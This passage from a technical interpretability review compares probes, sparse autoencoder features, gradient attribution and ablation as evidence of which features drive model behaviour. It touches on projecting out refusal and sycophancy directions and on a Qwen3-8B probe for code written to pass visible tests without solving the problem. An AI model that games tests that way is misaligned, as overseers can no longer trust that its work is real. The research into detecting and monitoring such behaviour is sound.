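| Activation-aware mask | 17.6 | 39.9 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1 | 4.9 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 16.4 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Alignment is misleading because it measures how much the readout changes per unit of activation but doesn't account for how active the feature is. For example, a feature with alignment 0.9 and activation 0.1 adds 0.09 to the readout, while one with alignment 0.3 and activation 4 adds 1.2. The second feature contributes 13 times as much, and ablating it removes a vector 40 times as long, but it ranks well below the first by alignment. Only 3 of the mask's 16 features were among the 16 most aligned.

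The gradient ranking has the same flaw. To a first approximation, ablating a feature changes the logit difference by −f_i times the gradient, so ablating an inactive feature has no effect, even if its gradient is large. The ranking also uses the gradient's absolute value, so it can select features that push the answer in opposite directions and partly cancel. Something similar happened when Tiwari and colleagues ablated more of the shared features. The flip rate rose to 31 percent with 96 ablated, then fell to 10 percent with all 126, because the lowest-ranked features moved the answer the other way.

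Low activation can't be the whole explanation, though. Ablating the most aligned features removed more than twice as much of the activation's length as ablating the shared ones, so the aligned features were active. Ablating them also changed the probe's readout more than ablating the shared features did, but it changed the model's answers less. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the shared set works because its features are both active and aligned, but neither ranking measures activation, and the gradient ranking barely correlates with it (r = 0.07). It remains unclear why the shared set works so much better than the top features in either ranking.

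They also describe the readout as running opposite to behaviour, which is true of the shared and the most aligned sets but not of the whole table. The mask's features changed both the readout and the answers most, and random features changed both least. So in this experiment, the features a probe reads most heavily are fairly good candidates for the ones that drive behaviour, when researchers count a feature's activation as well as its direction.

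### Which way the answers flipped

In a run on 800 statements, ablating the 16 shared features changed 86 answers from True to False and 4 from False to True. Tiwari and colleagues treat this consistency as a sign that the features are causal. However, the model had answered True to 710 of the 800 statements, so far more answers could change from True to False than the reverse. The ablation flipped 12.1 percent of the True answers and 4.4 percent of the False ones, a much smaller imbalance than 86 to 4.

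The share of correct answers fell from 40.3 to 33.0 percent, so about 74 of the 90 flips replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The model had been told to answer wrongly, so removing features associated with truth mostly made it follow that instruction more often. The features seem to supply some of the evidence for answering True, but this result doesn't suggest that they control honesty.

The effect also varied by topic. In a balanced sample, the ablation flipped 24 percent of answers to affirmative statements about Spanish–English translation. It flipped none of the answers to affirmative statements about which class an animal belongs to, but 14 percent when those statements were negated. The model may have been too confident about the affirmative animal statements for a small edit to change its answers.

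Tiwari and colleagues kept half of the statements out of the ranking. On that half, 28 shared features flipped 12.2 percent of answers, while 28 highly aligned features that were not shared flipped 8.5 percent. As in the main comparison, the shared features flipped more answers, but the gap was narrower.

### Is the probe's direction itself causal?

Projecting the entire probe direction out of the residual stream flipped 18.1 percent of answers. The direction is therefore a contributory cause of the answer, and these results don't show that what a probe decodes is independent of what the model uses. What failed was the attempt to find the responsible features by geometry alone. (Projecting out a random direction, as in amnesic probing, would be a fairer control than the 16 random features.)

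Tiwari and colleagues point out that the 16 shared features recover two-thirds of this effect, and conclude that the direction's influence is concentrated in them. That seems doubtful, because projection removes the whole component along the probe's direction, while ablating the shared features changes the readout by about 5 percent. If those features affected the answer mainly through the probe's direction, ablating them should have had a much smaller effect, unless larger changes on individual statements cancel out in the average. Much of their influence seems more likely to come from parts of their decoder directions that the probe doesn't read.

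One could easily check this by projecting w out of each decoder direction before the ablation, as Chanin and colleagues did with spelling. The mask's features are better candidates for carrying the direction's effect, because removing them changed the readout by 40 percent and flipped nearly as many answers as removing the whole direction did.

The features a probe reads can also depend on how it is trained. Tiwari and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on the same activations. Its training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 percent however strongly they penalised large weights, but with the strongest penalty, only about 4 of its top 30 features were also in the unpenalised probe's top 30. They excluded this probe because there was no single list of features to test. The truth direction avoids the problem because its formula has no such setting, though that doesn't make it the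 only reasonable probe for truth.

The SAE may also miss the probe's signal. Tiwari and colleagues tried their method on a second probe, for Qwen3-8B, that detects code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. The probe's readout on the original activations was 3.84. The SAE's reconstruction accounted for 1.00 of this, or 26 percent, and the reconstruction error accounted for the other 2.84.

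Ablating the 50 features with the highest mask weights flipped 32.7 percent of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction, but only 2.1 percent on the actual activations. A researcher who ablated those features and saw no change in the model's code could not conclude that the model ignores the probe's signal, because most of the signal would still be there. Computing w·(h − ĥ) first would reveal this and takes little compute.

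Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that all the behavioural evidence comes from one model, one layer, one SAE and one kind of question with a one-word answer. The finding that alignment alone is a poor guide probably holds in other settings, since it follows from the arithmetic whenever activations vary a lot. The exact flip rates and the advantage of the shared set may well not generalise.

### The necessity check for safety probes

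Developers who monitor a model for unwanted behaviour with a probe may want to use the probe's direction to detect the behaviour, steer the model away from it, or suppress it by projecting the direction out. A direction can work for both detection and steering without being the one that the model normally relies on.

Suppose a model refuses a request when the first coordinate of some activation is high, and the second coordinate tracks formal language, which is common in the refused examples. A probe trained on those examples might have the direction (0.3, 0.954). It detects refusals well because both coordinates correlate with refusal. Adding ten times this direction to an activation raises the first coordinate by 3, which could be enough to cause a refusal. But projecting the direction out of the activation (1, 0) leaves (0.91, −0.286), so the first coordinate, which causes the refusal,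 keeps 91 percent of its value.

In Gemma-2, the difference between average activations with and without refusal gives a direction that detects and steers refusal, but projecting it out made refusals 3 percentage points more common. Projecting out a direction found by logistic regression did suppress them. In Llama-3, removing the difference-of-averages direction suppressed sycophancy, while removing the logistic regression direction had no effect. No single method for finding a direction is reliable, so developers have to run the removal test on the direction they plan to use. If removal fails to suppress the behaviour, later layers may have compensated for it.

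### SAE features and probes as detectors

If SAE features were close to the model's own concepts, a classifier built from a few of them might outperform an ordinary probe, especially when labelled examples are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 binary classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared the results with those of five standard methods applied directly to the model's activations.

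Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who chooses whichever method does best on validation data and only then looks at the test score. This avoids the inflated scores that come from picking the best of many SAE probes on test results. When SAE probes were among the options, the practitioner chose one on 14 of the 113 tasks and had a slightly lower average test score than without them. SAE probes also didn't help on average when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or examples were mislabelled.

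An earlier, more favourable result came from taking each feature's maximum activation over all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes beat a baseline that used only the last token on 19.6 percent of tasks. When the baseline also used every token, the figure fell to 8.7 percent. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, also found that SAEs were not competitive at detecting concepts, and that simple differences between averages did best.

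A feature's success as a detector can also come from a quirk of the data. One of the tasks was to tell ChatGPT's writing from people's. A single feature reached an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. Ordinary probes also pick up such quirks, and the logistic regression on this task responded most strongly to punctuation too.

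These comparisons are evidence against using SAEs for classification, but they provide little evidence about whether features are causal units. A feature that represents a small part of a concept could be a mediocre classifier and still contribute to the model's answers. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might give only a slight advantage over an ordinary probe, which can combine any directions.

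### SAE features and probes as handles

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods by whether they could make a model mention a topic, such as coffee, chess or yoga. The probes for all ten topics were 100 percent accurate on training and test data, but the model reliably mentioned a topic only after large edits along the probe's direction, as was also true for SAE features.

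The logit lens, which takes its directions from the model's output word embeddings, generally did better. This is partly because the scoring counted a success when the word itself appeared, and a logit lens direction for "coffee" promotes that word. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of these methods and produced more coherent text.

Features that detect a concept about equally well can have completely different effects when used to steer the model. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched an SAE for features that represent a given concept. For Portuguese, many of the features they submitted separated Portuguese text from other text well. Three agents found the same feature as a human expert, and steering with it turned the model's answers into fluent Portuguese. Steering with features from four other agents produced no Portuguese on any of the six test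 prompts. These results cover only one language and few prompts. The steering test also didn't remove any features, so those that failed it could still contribute to the model's ordinary behaviour.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found directions in Gemma 2 models that distinguish people and things the model knows about from those it doesn't. Steering with these directions changed whether the model declined to answer. Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026), which includes all three tests, looked for the same kind of feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained for reasoning.

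The best single feature distinguished known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for a logistic regression probe one layer later. Vicentino calls the two statistically indistinguishable because their 95 percent intervals overlap (0.731 to 0.898 and 0.823 to 0.941), though the sample is too small to rule out an advantage for the probe. The feature is a useful detector, but steering with it did not make the model better at declining questions it couldn't answer.

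Vicentino then ablated 200 features together, about 0.3 percent of the dictionary. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations beyond that of random sets of the same size. A check of the answers by another language model showed that the ablation had made the model confabulate. On known entities, wrong answers rose from 62 to 77 percent and right answers fell from 8 percent to none. The size of the effect is therefore weaker evidence than it appears for a mechanism that recognises what the model knows.

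The random control showed that these features mattered more than others, but not that removing them did anything useful. Even before the ablation, only 8 percent of the model's answers about these entities were right, so the rise in wrong answers is better evidence of damage than the loss of right ones.

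## Why do probe evidence and ablation evidence disagree?

Some disagreements arise simply because the probe was weak. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested directions linked to capitulation, where a model gives up its answer, and required a validation score of about 0.70 before counting a direction as usable. Ablating directions that scored 0.632 and 0.710 changed nothing, while ablating one that scored 0.778 reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points. The direction at 0.632 was statistically significant, so a researcher who required only significance would have reported it as a discovery.

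But strong probes can mislead too. Tiwari and colleagues' truth probe was almost perfect, yet ablating the features most aligned with it changed few answers. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo and colleagues explain mathematically how this can happen and test their explanation on four models.

### Two predictions about one edit

Suppose we want to predict how an edit to a model's activations will change its output. Let H be the activations at one layer for every token position after the first, and let F(H) be the log-probability of the correct answer, scaled so that one unit is a standard deviation within the task. The edit adds a vector Δ(H) to the activations. This vector is the same on every prompt in steering, but it varies in ablation because ablation subtracts whatever the feature contributed on that prompt.

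One prediction needs only ordinary runs of the model. The researcher takes a probe score, such as the dot product of the feature's decoder direction with the residual stream at the last token, and fits a straight line that predicts F(H) from it. The slope β of that line is the probe coefficient. If an edit raises the score by 2 on average, the line implies that the output will rise by 2β. In general, the change the probe implies is

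ρ = β × (average change in the probe score)

This test favors probes because its probe learns to predict the model's own output. Most probes learn a label, such as true or false, that the model may not be using.

The other prediction uses the gradient, written ∇F(H). This is a list of slopes, one for each coordinate of H, giving how fast the output rises as that coordinate increases and the others stay fixed. Multiplying each slope by the edit's change to that coordinate and adding up the results gives the edit's approximate effect on one prompt. Guo and colleagues call the average over prompts the intervention attribution:

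α = E[Δ(H)·∇F(H)]

where E means the average. When the edit ablates a feature that is active at a single position, the effect on each prompt is minus the feature activation times the output's slope along the decoder direction. Suppose the activation is 5 on one prompt, where the slope is 0.02, and 1 on another, where the slope is 0.3. The predicted changes are −0.1 and −0.3, so α is −0.2.

The two predictions rely on different comparisons. β comes from comparing prompts that differ in their score and possibly in many other ways, while the gradient comes from comparing each prompt with a slightly edited version of itself.

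### What ordinary runs leave open

Guo and colleagues first show, in Proposition 1, that observed activations and outputs can't in general determine the effect of an edit that moves outside the observed range of variation.

Suppose a researcher has run two prompts, with activations (1, 0) and (3, 0) and outputs 1 and 3. The functions x₁, x₁ + 100x₂ and x₁ − 100x₂ all fit these data, because x₂ was zero both times. If the researcher then adds 1 to x₂, the output will change by 0, 100 or −100, depending on which function is correct, and the two prompts provide no evidence about which one is.

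The general proof uses the same construction with more coordinates. It adds the term ζ·(x − x₀) to the true function F, where x₀ is one of the observed activations and ζ is a direction at right angles to every difference between observed activations. The term is zero at every observed activation, so the new function gives the same outputs on all the data, and every correlation, difference of averages and probe coefficient stays the same. The effect of the edit, however, shifts by the dot product of ζ with the average edit. Changing the length or sign of ζ can therefore produce any effect, positive or negative, unless the average edit lies entirely within the directions in which the observed activations vary. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) had made a similar argument about classifiers, showing that explanations of their decisions are easy to manipulate, and proposed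 keeping only the part of an explanation that lies along the data.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the median share of a steering edit that lay outside the observed variation was over 99.9 percent. They grouped prompts by task, answer and length, and no group they evaluated had more than eleven prompts. Eleven points can vary along at most ten independent directions, while their models' residual streams have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions at each position.

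That figure is mostly a consequence of the small groups. The observed range would grow with many more prompts, and Guo and colleagues point out that their result doesn't show that activations in general occupy few directions. The proposition also allows implausible alternative functions, with slopes of a million in some untested direction. A better reading is that inferring the effects of edits from correlations requires an extra assumption about how the model behaves outside the observed data. A researcher who has the model's weights doesn't need that assumption, because they can compute the gradient of the real F with one backward pass, as in training.

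### Three sources of the gap

Once the gradient is known, Guo and colleagues can account exactly for the difference between the two predictions. Their Theorem 1 is

ρ − α = s + c − e

where s is a curvature term (they call it the Stein residual), c is an omitted-variable term, and e measures whether the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together. They give an example in which each one is the whole of the gap:

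| Activations | Output | Edit | ρ | α | Term responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | s = −2 |
| (X, X), always equal | Second coordinate | Add 1 to the first coordinate | 1 | 0 | c = 1 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Ablate to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | e = −0.5 |

The curvature term arises because a line fitted across prompts can have a different slope from the function at any one prompt. In the first example, the function x³ passes through (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so the line through those points has a slope of 1, while the function's own slope, 3x², is 3 at both. The term is zero if the output is a straight-line function of the activations, or if the activations follow a normal distribution.

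The omitted-variable term is probably the most familiar. In the second example, the two coordinates are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly with a slope of 1, which implies that raising that coordinate by 1 will raise the output by 1. But the gradient is (0, 1) and the edit is (1, 0), so the attribution is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. The probe was accurate because the coordinates were always equal, and the edit makes them differ.

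In real activations, a direction's score is often closely linked to the rest of the activation. Guo and colleagues estimate that the rest of the activation predicts about 99 percent of the variation in a typical selected direction's score. Feature splitting and absorption add to the problem because they spread one concept over features that are active together. A regression on every coordinate at once would in principle remove the effect of these links, but it would need more prompts than there are coordinates.

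Ordinary probes, which use many coordinates of one vector, can also learn a direction that differs from the one the concept moves the activation along. Suppose the first coordinate is a concept plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But when the concept appears, the activation moves along (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction would also lower the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect.

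Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this pattern in three models. They tested a range of directions, from one that corrects for variation within each class, as the probe above does, to the plain difference between the class averages. They measured how well each direction detected truthfulness or sentiment and how well it steered the model, adjusting the steering strength so that every direction disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of averages than the best probe was. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that restricting a probe to directions with large downstream effects made it much better at steering while mostly preserving its ability to detect the concept. Neither result necessarily applies to removal, since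 for refusal in Gemma-2, projecting out the difference of averages failed but projecting out a logistic regression direction worked.

The last term, e, matters only when the size of the edit varies between prompts, so it is zero for steering. In the example with activations of 5 and 1, the average activation is 3 and the average slope is 0.16. Multiplying these averages predicts that ablation will change the output by −0.48, more than twice the α of −0.2. This overestimates the effect because the feature was most active where the model was least sensitive to it, and averaging activation and slope separately ignores that relationship.

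### When the feature is active somewhere else

Guo and colleagues apply the theorem to ablation in a corollary, which states that an ablation's attribution is the product of average activation and average slope, plus a correction for the two varying together. In the example, these terms are −0.48 and 0.28. The correction is often large for SAE features because they are inactive most of the time, so their averages describe few actual prompts. Across their four models, the correction was larger than the product of averages for 17 to 52 percent of feature-task combinations and reversed the sign of the prediction for 4 to 26 percent.

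Token position explains the other part of the disagreement. Ablating a feature lowers the probe score at the last token by the feature's activation there. If the feature is never active at the last token, ablating it doesn't change the score, and ρ is zero. The real effect can still be large if the feature was active at earlier tokens. So a probe can be accurate about the last token and still miss a feature entirely.

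### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues tested these ideas on eleven tasks, including country capitals, antonyms and two-digit subtraction. They used one SAE at one layer in each of GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They chose candidate features with FDFI, a statistical method that scores each feature's importance while allowing for its correlations with the others. Each pair in the table is one feature on one task.

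| Model | Pairs | Median size of attribution relative to probe coefficient (%) | Ablation sign correct, gradient (%) | Ablation sign correct, probe (%) | Pairs with an effect the probe misses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6 | 92 | 21 | 37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2 | 91 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8 | 93 | 17 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2 | 97 | 35 | 4 |

The ratios in the third column are for steering by one unit along a feature's decoder direction. They suggest that the probe overstates the effect by a factor of 20 to 35, but much of this could be noise, because a slope fitted to a few prompts can be very large by chance. Guo and colleagues simulated the results they would expect if the true coefficient equalled the attribution and the two differed only through sampling error. The median simulated ratio was between 7 and 23 percent, already far below 100. None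 of the 20,000 simulations gave a ratio as low as the real one in any model, so the gap is real. But its exact size isn't a reliable measure of probe bias, and tests on individual pairs found a clear gap for only 227 of 756.

The same caution applies to direction. The attribution and the coefficient had opposite signs in 22 to 36 percent of pairs, but noise alone would have produced more disagreement than that. The 141 pairs in which both numbers were clearly different from zero are better evidence, and 27 of them had opposite signs.

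To check the attribution, Guo and colleagues steered the models by small amounts along the directions with the largest probe coefficients. The attribution was closer than the coefficient to the measured effect in all 380 cases, and its median error was about a tenth of a percent or less. This is nearly guaranteed, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step. In a harder test with larger steps, they steered the FDFI features by an amount equal to each feature's maximum activation. The attribution was still closer than the coefficient in at least 98 percent of pairs, but the measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half its size in 4 to 24 percent of pairs. At five times that amount, the attribution was off by more than half in most pairs.

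The ablation results are more useful here because ablation removes a feature's whole activation rather than changing it slightly. The gradient predicted the right sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases where ablation had any effect. The probe scored only 17 to 35 percent, which is below chance, because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive at the last token. It predicted zero more often than it predicted the wrong sign. The gradient predicted the size of effects less reliably in the Gemma models, where its correlation with the measured effects averaged about 0.6, compared with more than 0.94 in GPT-2 and Llama. The probe's correlation was at most 0.42 in any model.

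The last column of the table counts features whose ablation had a non-negligible attribution while the probe predicted almost no change. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, 212 of these 216 features were never active at the last token, as the corollary describes. Averaging the probe's score over every position in the prompt almost eliminated these omissions, but the averaged probes still overstated the effects and often got the sign wrong. The choice of SAE doesn't seem to explain the gap between probe and ablation results either, since the gap remained with a second SAE in all three models for which Guo and colleagues found a suitable one.

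They illustrate the difference with Gemma-2-9B completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first raised this only to 0.353, although the edit was four times as large as the one that ablated the feature ranked 23rd, which raised it to 0.403. The gradient predicted both changes well. (Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards, by a rule that required the attribution to come out ahead, so it shows what can happen and not how often.)

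### Attribution patching and its errors

The calculation behind α is older than the theory. Researchers know it as attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a fast approximation to activation patching. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces one activation with its value from a slightly different prompt, and measures the change in the output. Each replacement needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates the change by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient:

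estimated effect = (new activation − old activation)·gradient

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component at once. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster for testing every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Marks and colleagues used such estimates to find their feature circuits. Nanda recommends using them to generate hypotheses, then checking those hypotheses with real interventions. He reports that the method works fairly well for small pieces of a model, such as the output of one head, but badly for a whole residual stream vector.

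The attribution estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout the edit, which is often false. The resulting error can be large, as in Guo and colleagues' third example, where the activation is 0 or 2, the output is x²/4, and ablation sets the activation to 0. The output falls by 0 on half the prompts and by 1 on the other half, an average change of −0.5. This matches the probe's estimate exactly, while the attribution of −1 is twice as large. The theorem is still correct, because α is defined as the effect of the edit at the starting slope. But an exact formula for the gap between ρ and α doesn't show which is the better guide to a full ablation, so that has to be tested by experiment.

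A gradient estimate can also be far too small. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of an output 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply from zero and then flattens. At x = 1, setting x to zero lowers the output by 0.993, but the slope there is only 0.034, so the gradient estimate misses almost all of the effect.

Log-probabilities flatten in the same way when a model is confident. If the right token has a probability of 90 percent and a feature adds 2 to its logit, the gradient predicts that removing the feature will lower the log-probability by 0.2, but it actually falls by 0.49. Attention weights flatten too, and *AtP* (2024) deals with this by recomputing them exactly and using the gradient only for the computation that comes after them. Researchers who rank features by attribution should therefore expect to miss some important ones, particularly on prompts where the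 model is confident.

Tests on real components show that these errors aren't rare. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and true effects for the connections between components and found a fairly weak relationship, with an R² of 0.27. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to nonlinear processing in later layers, and proposed adding a second-order term for how the gradient changes along the edit. For a single coordinate, the estimate becomes

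F′(a)δ + ½F″(a)δ²

where a is the old activation, δ is the change, F′ is the slope and F″ is the rate at which the slope changes. In the x²/4 example, with a = 2 and δ = −2, this gives −2 + 1 = −1, which is the true effect on that prompt.

Correction works less well in real models. Zhang and Wang measured the average error in the estimates for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of effects. In GPT-2 on the two-name task, the error fell from 18 to 12 percent with one correction, and to 3 percent when they split the edit into five steps and corrected each. On factual questions in Gemma-2-2B, five steps reduced it only from 52 to 41 percent. In Pythia-410M on the two-name task, a single correction increased the error because the edit was too large for one correction. The error also affects which components a researcher would choose. One GPT-2 head ranked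 7th by true effect but 27th by the uncorrected estimate.

These experiments mostly patched attention heads and neurons, so they don't contradict Guo and colleagues' better results for SAE features. Removing one sparse feature is often a small edit, and Nanda expects the approximation to work for small edits. Predicting the sign of an effect is also easier than predicting its size. The approximation can still fail when researchers remove several features together. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, Guo and colleagues ablated two different sets of ten features. Based on the summed gradient predictions, each ablation should have made "Italian" more likely, but both made it less likely.

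### Why a gradient ranking failed on the truth probe

If gradients predict ablations this well, it's odd that Tiwari and colleagues' highest-gradient features flipped slightly fewer answers than the features most aligned with their probe. Tiwari and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that a gradient is only a local approximation and that a feature with a high gradient may hardly be active. The second reason seems more important, because Guo and colleagues used the same local approximation and got the sign right for over 90 percent of ablations, including in the base version of the model that Tiwari and colleagues used.

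The two studies calculated different quantities. Tiwari and colleagues' ranking uses only the average size of the gradient, whereas the ablation attribution multiplies the gradient by the activation on each prompt before averaging, and keeps the sign.

Dropping the sign may matter as much as ignoring the activation. A feature that raises the output on half the prompts and lowers it on the rest still gets a high score. Low activation can't explain the whole failure, because ablating the high-gradient features shifted the probe's readout a little, so some of them must have been active. Ranking the same features by activation times gradient, with the sign kept, would show how much of the failure each problem explains. Only the final ablations would require new runs of the model.

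### Using attribution to choose features

Guo and colleagues also tested whether attribution helps researchers choose which features to ablate. For each combination of model and task, they used part of the data to choose sets of up to ten features by different rules, then ablated each set on held-out prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by probe coefficient in all 28 combinations. In Gemma-2-9B, the attribution sets changed the answer's log-probability by an average of 2.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 for the coefficient sets. The coefficient sets had little effect partly because their features were rarely active on the held-out prompts, so ablating them removed very little. The advantage of attribution over the other three rules remained after Guo and colleagues divided each effect by the size of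 the edit.

The comparison with FDFI was mixed. Attribution did better in 23 of the 28 combinations and on average in three of the models, but worse on average in Gemma-2-2B. When Guo and colleagues allowed for variation between tasks, the results were consistent with no overall difference. FDFI performed well without using gradients, which shows that a statistic can be a decent way to find features worth testing even if, in theory, it doesn't determine their effects.

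Researchers also don't always want a large effect. The attribution sets were chosen to have the largest predicted effect on the answer, so it isn't surprising that they had the largest measured effect. Guo and colleagues measured only the log-probability of the correct answer, and a set of features that damaged the model's general processing could score well on that measure. They say that attribution doesn't establish whether a feature is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour.

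Their prompts were short, mostly a single templated sentence or sum with a brief answer, and the Llama results come from only 23 pairs. In longer text, a feature can be active at many more positions, so removing it everywhere makes a larger edit and a first-order estimate of the effect becomes less reliable. Anyone who uses attribution to pick features from such text should still ablate them and measure the effect.

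## Does a feature that detects a concept in one domain detect it in another?

Ablating a feature changes nothing on text where the feature is inactive, so anyone who plans to ablate a feature in a new domain first needs to know whether it still detects its concept there. Detection alone doesn't establish a causal effect, because a feature can be active in the new domain without affecting the output.

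Arabic script looks much the same in a recipe and in a news report, so a feature that detects it in one should easily transfer to the other. Transfer is harder for abstract concepts. An unanswerable question about a history passage shares few words with an unsolvable equation, so a feature for both would have to respond to the fact that neither can be answered.

### A test on answerability

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*. They looked for features that distinguish questions a model can answer from questions it can't, using five datasets:

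- SQuAD pairs a passage with a question that the passage may or may not answer.
- IDK has questions in the same style.
- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage.
- Equation gives values for some variables and then an expression, such as n / v, which may contain a variable with no value.
- Celebrity asks for the age of either a famous actor or a person with a randomly generated name.

They used public SAEs with about 131,000 features for layers 20 and 31 of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. For each feature, they fitted a slope and an intercept to predict answerability from the feature's value at the last token of each of 2,000 SQuAD examples. They then tested the best features on the other four datasets. For comparison, they trained linear probes on the residual stream on the same examples.

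At layer 31, the best features were about 80 percent accurate on SQuAD, and the probes were about 90 percent accurate. The probes' lead is unsurprising, since thousands of weights are fitted to the training data for a probe and only two numbers for a single feature.

Results on the other datasets were erratic. Several features and the probe did well on Equation. A few features matched the probe on IDK and also did fairly well on Celebrity, where the probe did badly. The features did badly on BoolQ. Accuracy was generally worse at layer 20. Choosing features and training probes on BoolQ instead of SQuAD could make transfer much worse, perhaps because BoolQ's unanswerable examples were all made by pairing a passage with a question from a similar example.

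Five rephrasings of the SQuAD prompt made little difference to the features or the probe, so wording doesn't explain these failures. Groups of up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets did no better than the best single feature.

However, when Heindrich and colleagues repeated the search on each dataset separately, they found a better feature every time, with over 80 percent accuracy. Most of these were not among the features the SQuAD search had ranked highest, so the researchers attribute much of the failure to the search procedure.

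That diagnosis assumes the features found on each dataset represent answerability. The best feature for Celebrity might only distinguish famous names from common ones, and the best feature for Equation might detect a letter that hasn't appeared before. The SAE has a good detector for each dataset, but it may have no feature for answerability in general.

The main results also used each feature's value before the encoder applies its threshold. This value can separate answerable from unanswerable questions even if it never reaches the threshold. The feature would then count as a good detector although it is never active, and ablating it would have no effect. The results that matter for ablation are those based on actual activations, where Heindrich and colleagues found fewer relevant features, though some still transferred well.

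Probes trained on different random samples of SQuAD had very similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets still depended heavily on the sample, so similar directions don't guarantee similar transfer. The SAE features' encoder directions were only slightly similar to the probes' directions and even less similar to one another, as one would expect if each feature tracks a different cue.

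### The text an SAE learns from

A search can fail because the SAE has split the concept or absorbed it into narrower features, or because the concept was rare in the SAE's training text.

An SAE's training text can greatly affect how many features it takes to represent a concept. Two SAEs from 2024 for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, had the same design and number of features, but one was trained on general web text and the other on chat logs. Each was tested on rebuilding the model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests, from as few decoder directions as possible. It took more than 32 features from the web SAE to do better than one from the chat SAE.

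Harmful requests are probably so rare in web text that a feature for them would barely reduce the reconstruction error. The SAE's training text mattered more than the model version. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat logs reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. The exact numbers could easily change, because the comparison used one small model and one SAE per condition, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

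Training a new SAE for every domain takes a lot of compute. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) propose SAE Boost, a method that needs less. They keep the original SAE fixed and train a small second one on text from the new domain. The second SAE receives the same activation h but is trained to predict the first one's reconstruction error, h − ĥ. The new reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs.

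For Qwen2.5-7B, 1,024 features were added for each domain, with about five active at a time. The share of variance explained by the reconstruction rose from 46 to 73 percent on Russian text, from 57 to 72 percent on chemistry and from 69 to 77 percent on United Nations debates. On general text it stayed at about 72 percent. Fine-tuning the whole SAE on the debates instead raised the share to 85 percent on the debates but lowered it to 52 percent on general text.

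The advantage over simpler methods is small. Adding 1,024 randomly initialised features to the original SAE and training only those did equally well on the debates, though with slightly more features active. The gains show that the original SAE had left a lot of domain-specific information in its error. Ablating the original features leaves that information in place, but a second SAE could turn some of it into features that researchers can ablate. However, explained variance doesn't show whether those features detect recognisable concepts.

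### Features that detect a cue

A feature can also fail to transfer because it never detected the concept. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) investigates this possibility for reasoning. Researchers often find "reasoning features" by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions and ordinary text. But step-by-step solutions also use words like "wait" and "let" more often, so the comparison would also select a feature that detects only those words.

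Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. When they inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into ordinary text, between 45 and 90 percent of the features became significantly more active.

That range includes small effects and counts each feature by its strongest response across several ways of inserting the words. In the main experiments, on three models, 23 to 66 percent of features showed a large effect (a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations), so a few words can still imitate the supposed concept of many features.

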